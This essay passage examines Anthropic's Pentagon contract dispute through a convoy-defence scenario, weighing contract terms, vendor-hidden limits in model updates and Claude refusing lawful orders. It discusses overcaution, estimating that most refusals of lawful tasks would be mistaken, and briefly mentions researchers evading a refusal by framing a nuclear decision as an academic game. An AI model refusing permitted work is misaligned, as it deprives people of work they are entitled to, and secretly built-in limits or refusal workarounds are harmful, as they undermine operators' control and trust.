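A contract term, a change to the software and a refusal by the model could each stop a commander from using Claude, but different people decide in each case. Suppose a naval commander must escort a convoy through a strait where armed speedboats may attack under heavy jamming. The commander orders a Claude-based system on each escort ship to identify hostile boats and launch drones at them for six hours, without anyone approving each attack. A speedboat at 40 knots covers the last five kilometres in about four minutes.

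The order breaks Anthropic's contract. A legal adviser can point this out when the staff plans the escort, and the commander can then have a sailor approve each launch or use another company's software. If the commander goes ahead anyway, the contract won't stop the drones. According to undisputed evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't enforce its military terms by technical means or see what military users ask Claude. It could only complain or end the agreement afterwards, if it found out. The officials who signed the contract accepted the limit in advance, but the commander decides on the day whether to respect it. Under the telephone arrangement that Michael described, an Anthropic employee would decide instead.

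Anthropic also can't alter or shut down a model that the military has installed, so it can't interfere during the escort. It can only supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The government first claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, then dropped the claim and argued that the company might hide new limits in a future model. The D.C. Circuit considered Anthropic's control over training and possible updates sufficient, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains.

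Hidden limits are a problem because testers can easily miss a rare fault, as with the agent that proposed moving the screening unit. If a limit affected only requests about speedboats, testers who never mentioned speedboats would miss it. Anthropic's engineers would then have decided months earlier what the ships could do, without the commander knowing. But any supplier could do this, and there is no evidence that Anthropic has.

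Finally, Claude might refuse the order because of its training, even if the contract allowed it. The crew would then have four minutes to launch the drones themselves. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of broad principles, such as weighing helpfulness against harm. Its engineers would have shaped a general tendency, which the model would have applied to this order. Nobody at the company would have considered this convoy or would learn of the refusal.

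Claude's training can therefore lead it to refuse a task that the contract permits or carry out one that the contract forbids. This makes the Pentagon's demand a poor remedy for what it feared, because removing two sentences from a contract would not have changed how the model behaved in the strait. At the May hearing Katsas said that, leaving aside any "kill switch", the concern remained that "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That is equally true of the models that would replace Claude. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, raised a concern specific to Anthropic, that the company might come up with new red lines. A contract could address that by fixing the limits for its whole duration.

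### A soldier's duty to refuse

American soldiers must obey lawful orders. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, they may assume an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Following orders is no defense if a person of ordinary sense would have known they were unlawful. In 1971 a court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, although he said he had been following orders. But under the Pentagon's law of war manual, soldiers need not examine every order for doubtful legal points.

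The duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders gives little support to Anthropic's contract terms, which exclude some lawful uses. The order in the strait isn't manifestly unlawful, because boats attacking a convoy are legitimate targets. A sailor who refused it on the grounds that autonomous weapons are unreliable could face a court martial. Anthropic was more like a civilian who declines a job and explains why before anybody depends on the work.

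The comparison works better for a trained refusal, provided that the refusal covers only manifest crimes. A sailor ordered to fire on survivors in the water would have a duty to refuse. If software that always obeys replaces the sailor, nobody is left to refuse except the officer who gave the order.

A model is still a poor substitute for the sailor in several ways. It may have only the information someone has typed, while the sailor can look at the water. The sailor may have to justify a refusal before a court martial, which discourages frivolous ones. Copies of one model may also all refuse the same lawful order and leave a whole fleet without its drones, whereas sailors make different mistakes from one another. Users can sometimes get round a model's refusal by rewording the request, as researchers did when they presented a nuclear decision as a move in an academic game.

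### The case for and against a model that can refuse

The strongest reason to want a model that sometimes refuses orders is that governments have always needed many people to carry out a large crime, and some of those people refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. Watching a whole population once took thousands of analysts, but with a model that never refuses, it might take only a few. Refusals can also protect a commander from the model's mistakes if it declines tasks it is likely to get wrong.

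However, most refusals would probably be mistakes, because manifestly unlawful requests are rare. Suppose ten in every million requests are manifestly unlawful, and a model refuses nine of them along with one in every 1,000 lawful requests. It would then refuse about 1,000 lawful requests for every nine unlawful ones, so more than 99 per cent of its refusals would be wrong. Patriot had the same problem with false alarms. Critics can also object that nobody elected the engineers who choose what the model refuses.

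Some mistaken refusals do far more harm than others, so these numbers don't settle the question. An analyst who can't get a summary of an intercept loses a few minutes, but a ship under attack could be sunk. A sensible design would therefore have the model refuse openly and at once, and hand the task back to a person. The officer in the strait could then launch the drones by hand. The refusal would remove the model's help without blocking the operation, much as a commander can ask someone else when a sailor refuses. In mass surveillance, a refusal would be a much bigger obstacle, because no staff could do the work by hand. The design is also little help when a drone is jammed and can't hand the task back to anyone, so people have to decide the limits for such weapons before launch.

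A refusal comes close to a veto when the military has no alternative. The six-month phase-out suggests that the Pentagon couldn't replace Claude immediately. If a second company's model were ready on the same network, a refusal might delay the military by only a minute, though both models might refuse the same request.

The Pentagon could also measure refusals before it installs a model. Its testers could submit lawful but unpleasant requests, such as summarising intercepts about killings, along with plainly criminal ones, and count how many of each the model refuses. The contract could set a maximum refusal rate for lawful tasks and require the supplier to disclose what it has trained the model to refuse. Commanders would know before an operation which tasks needed a person ready to take over if the model refused.
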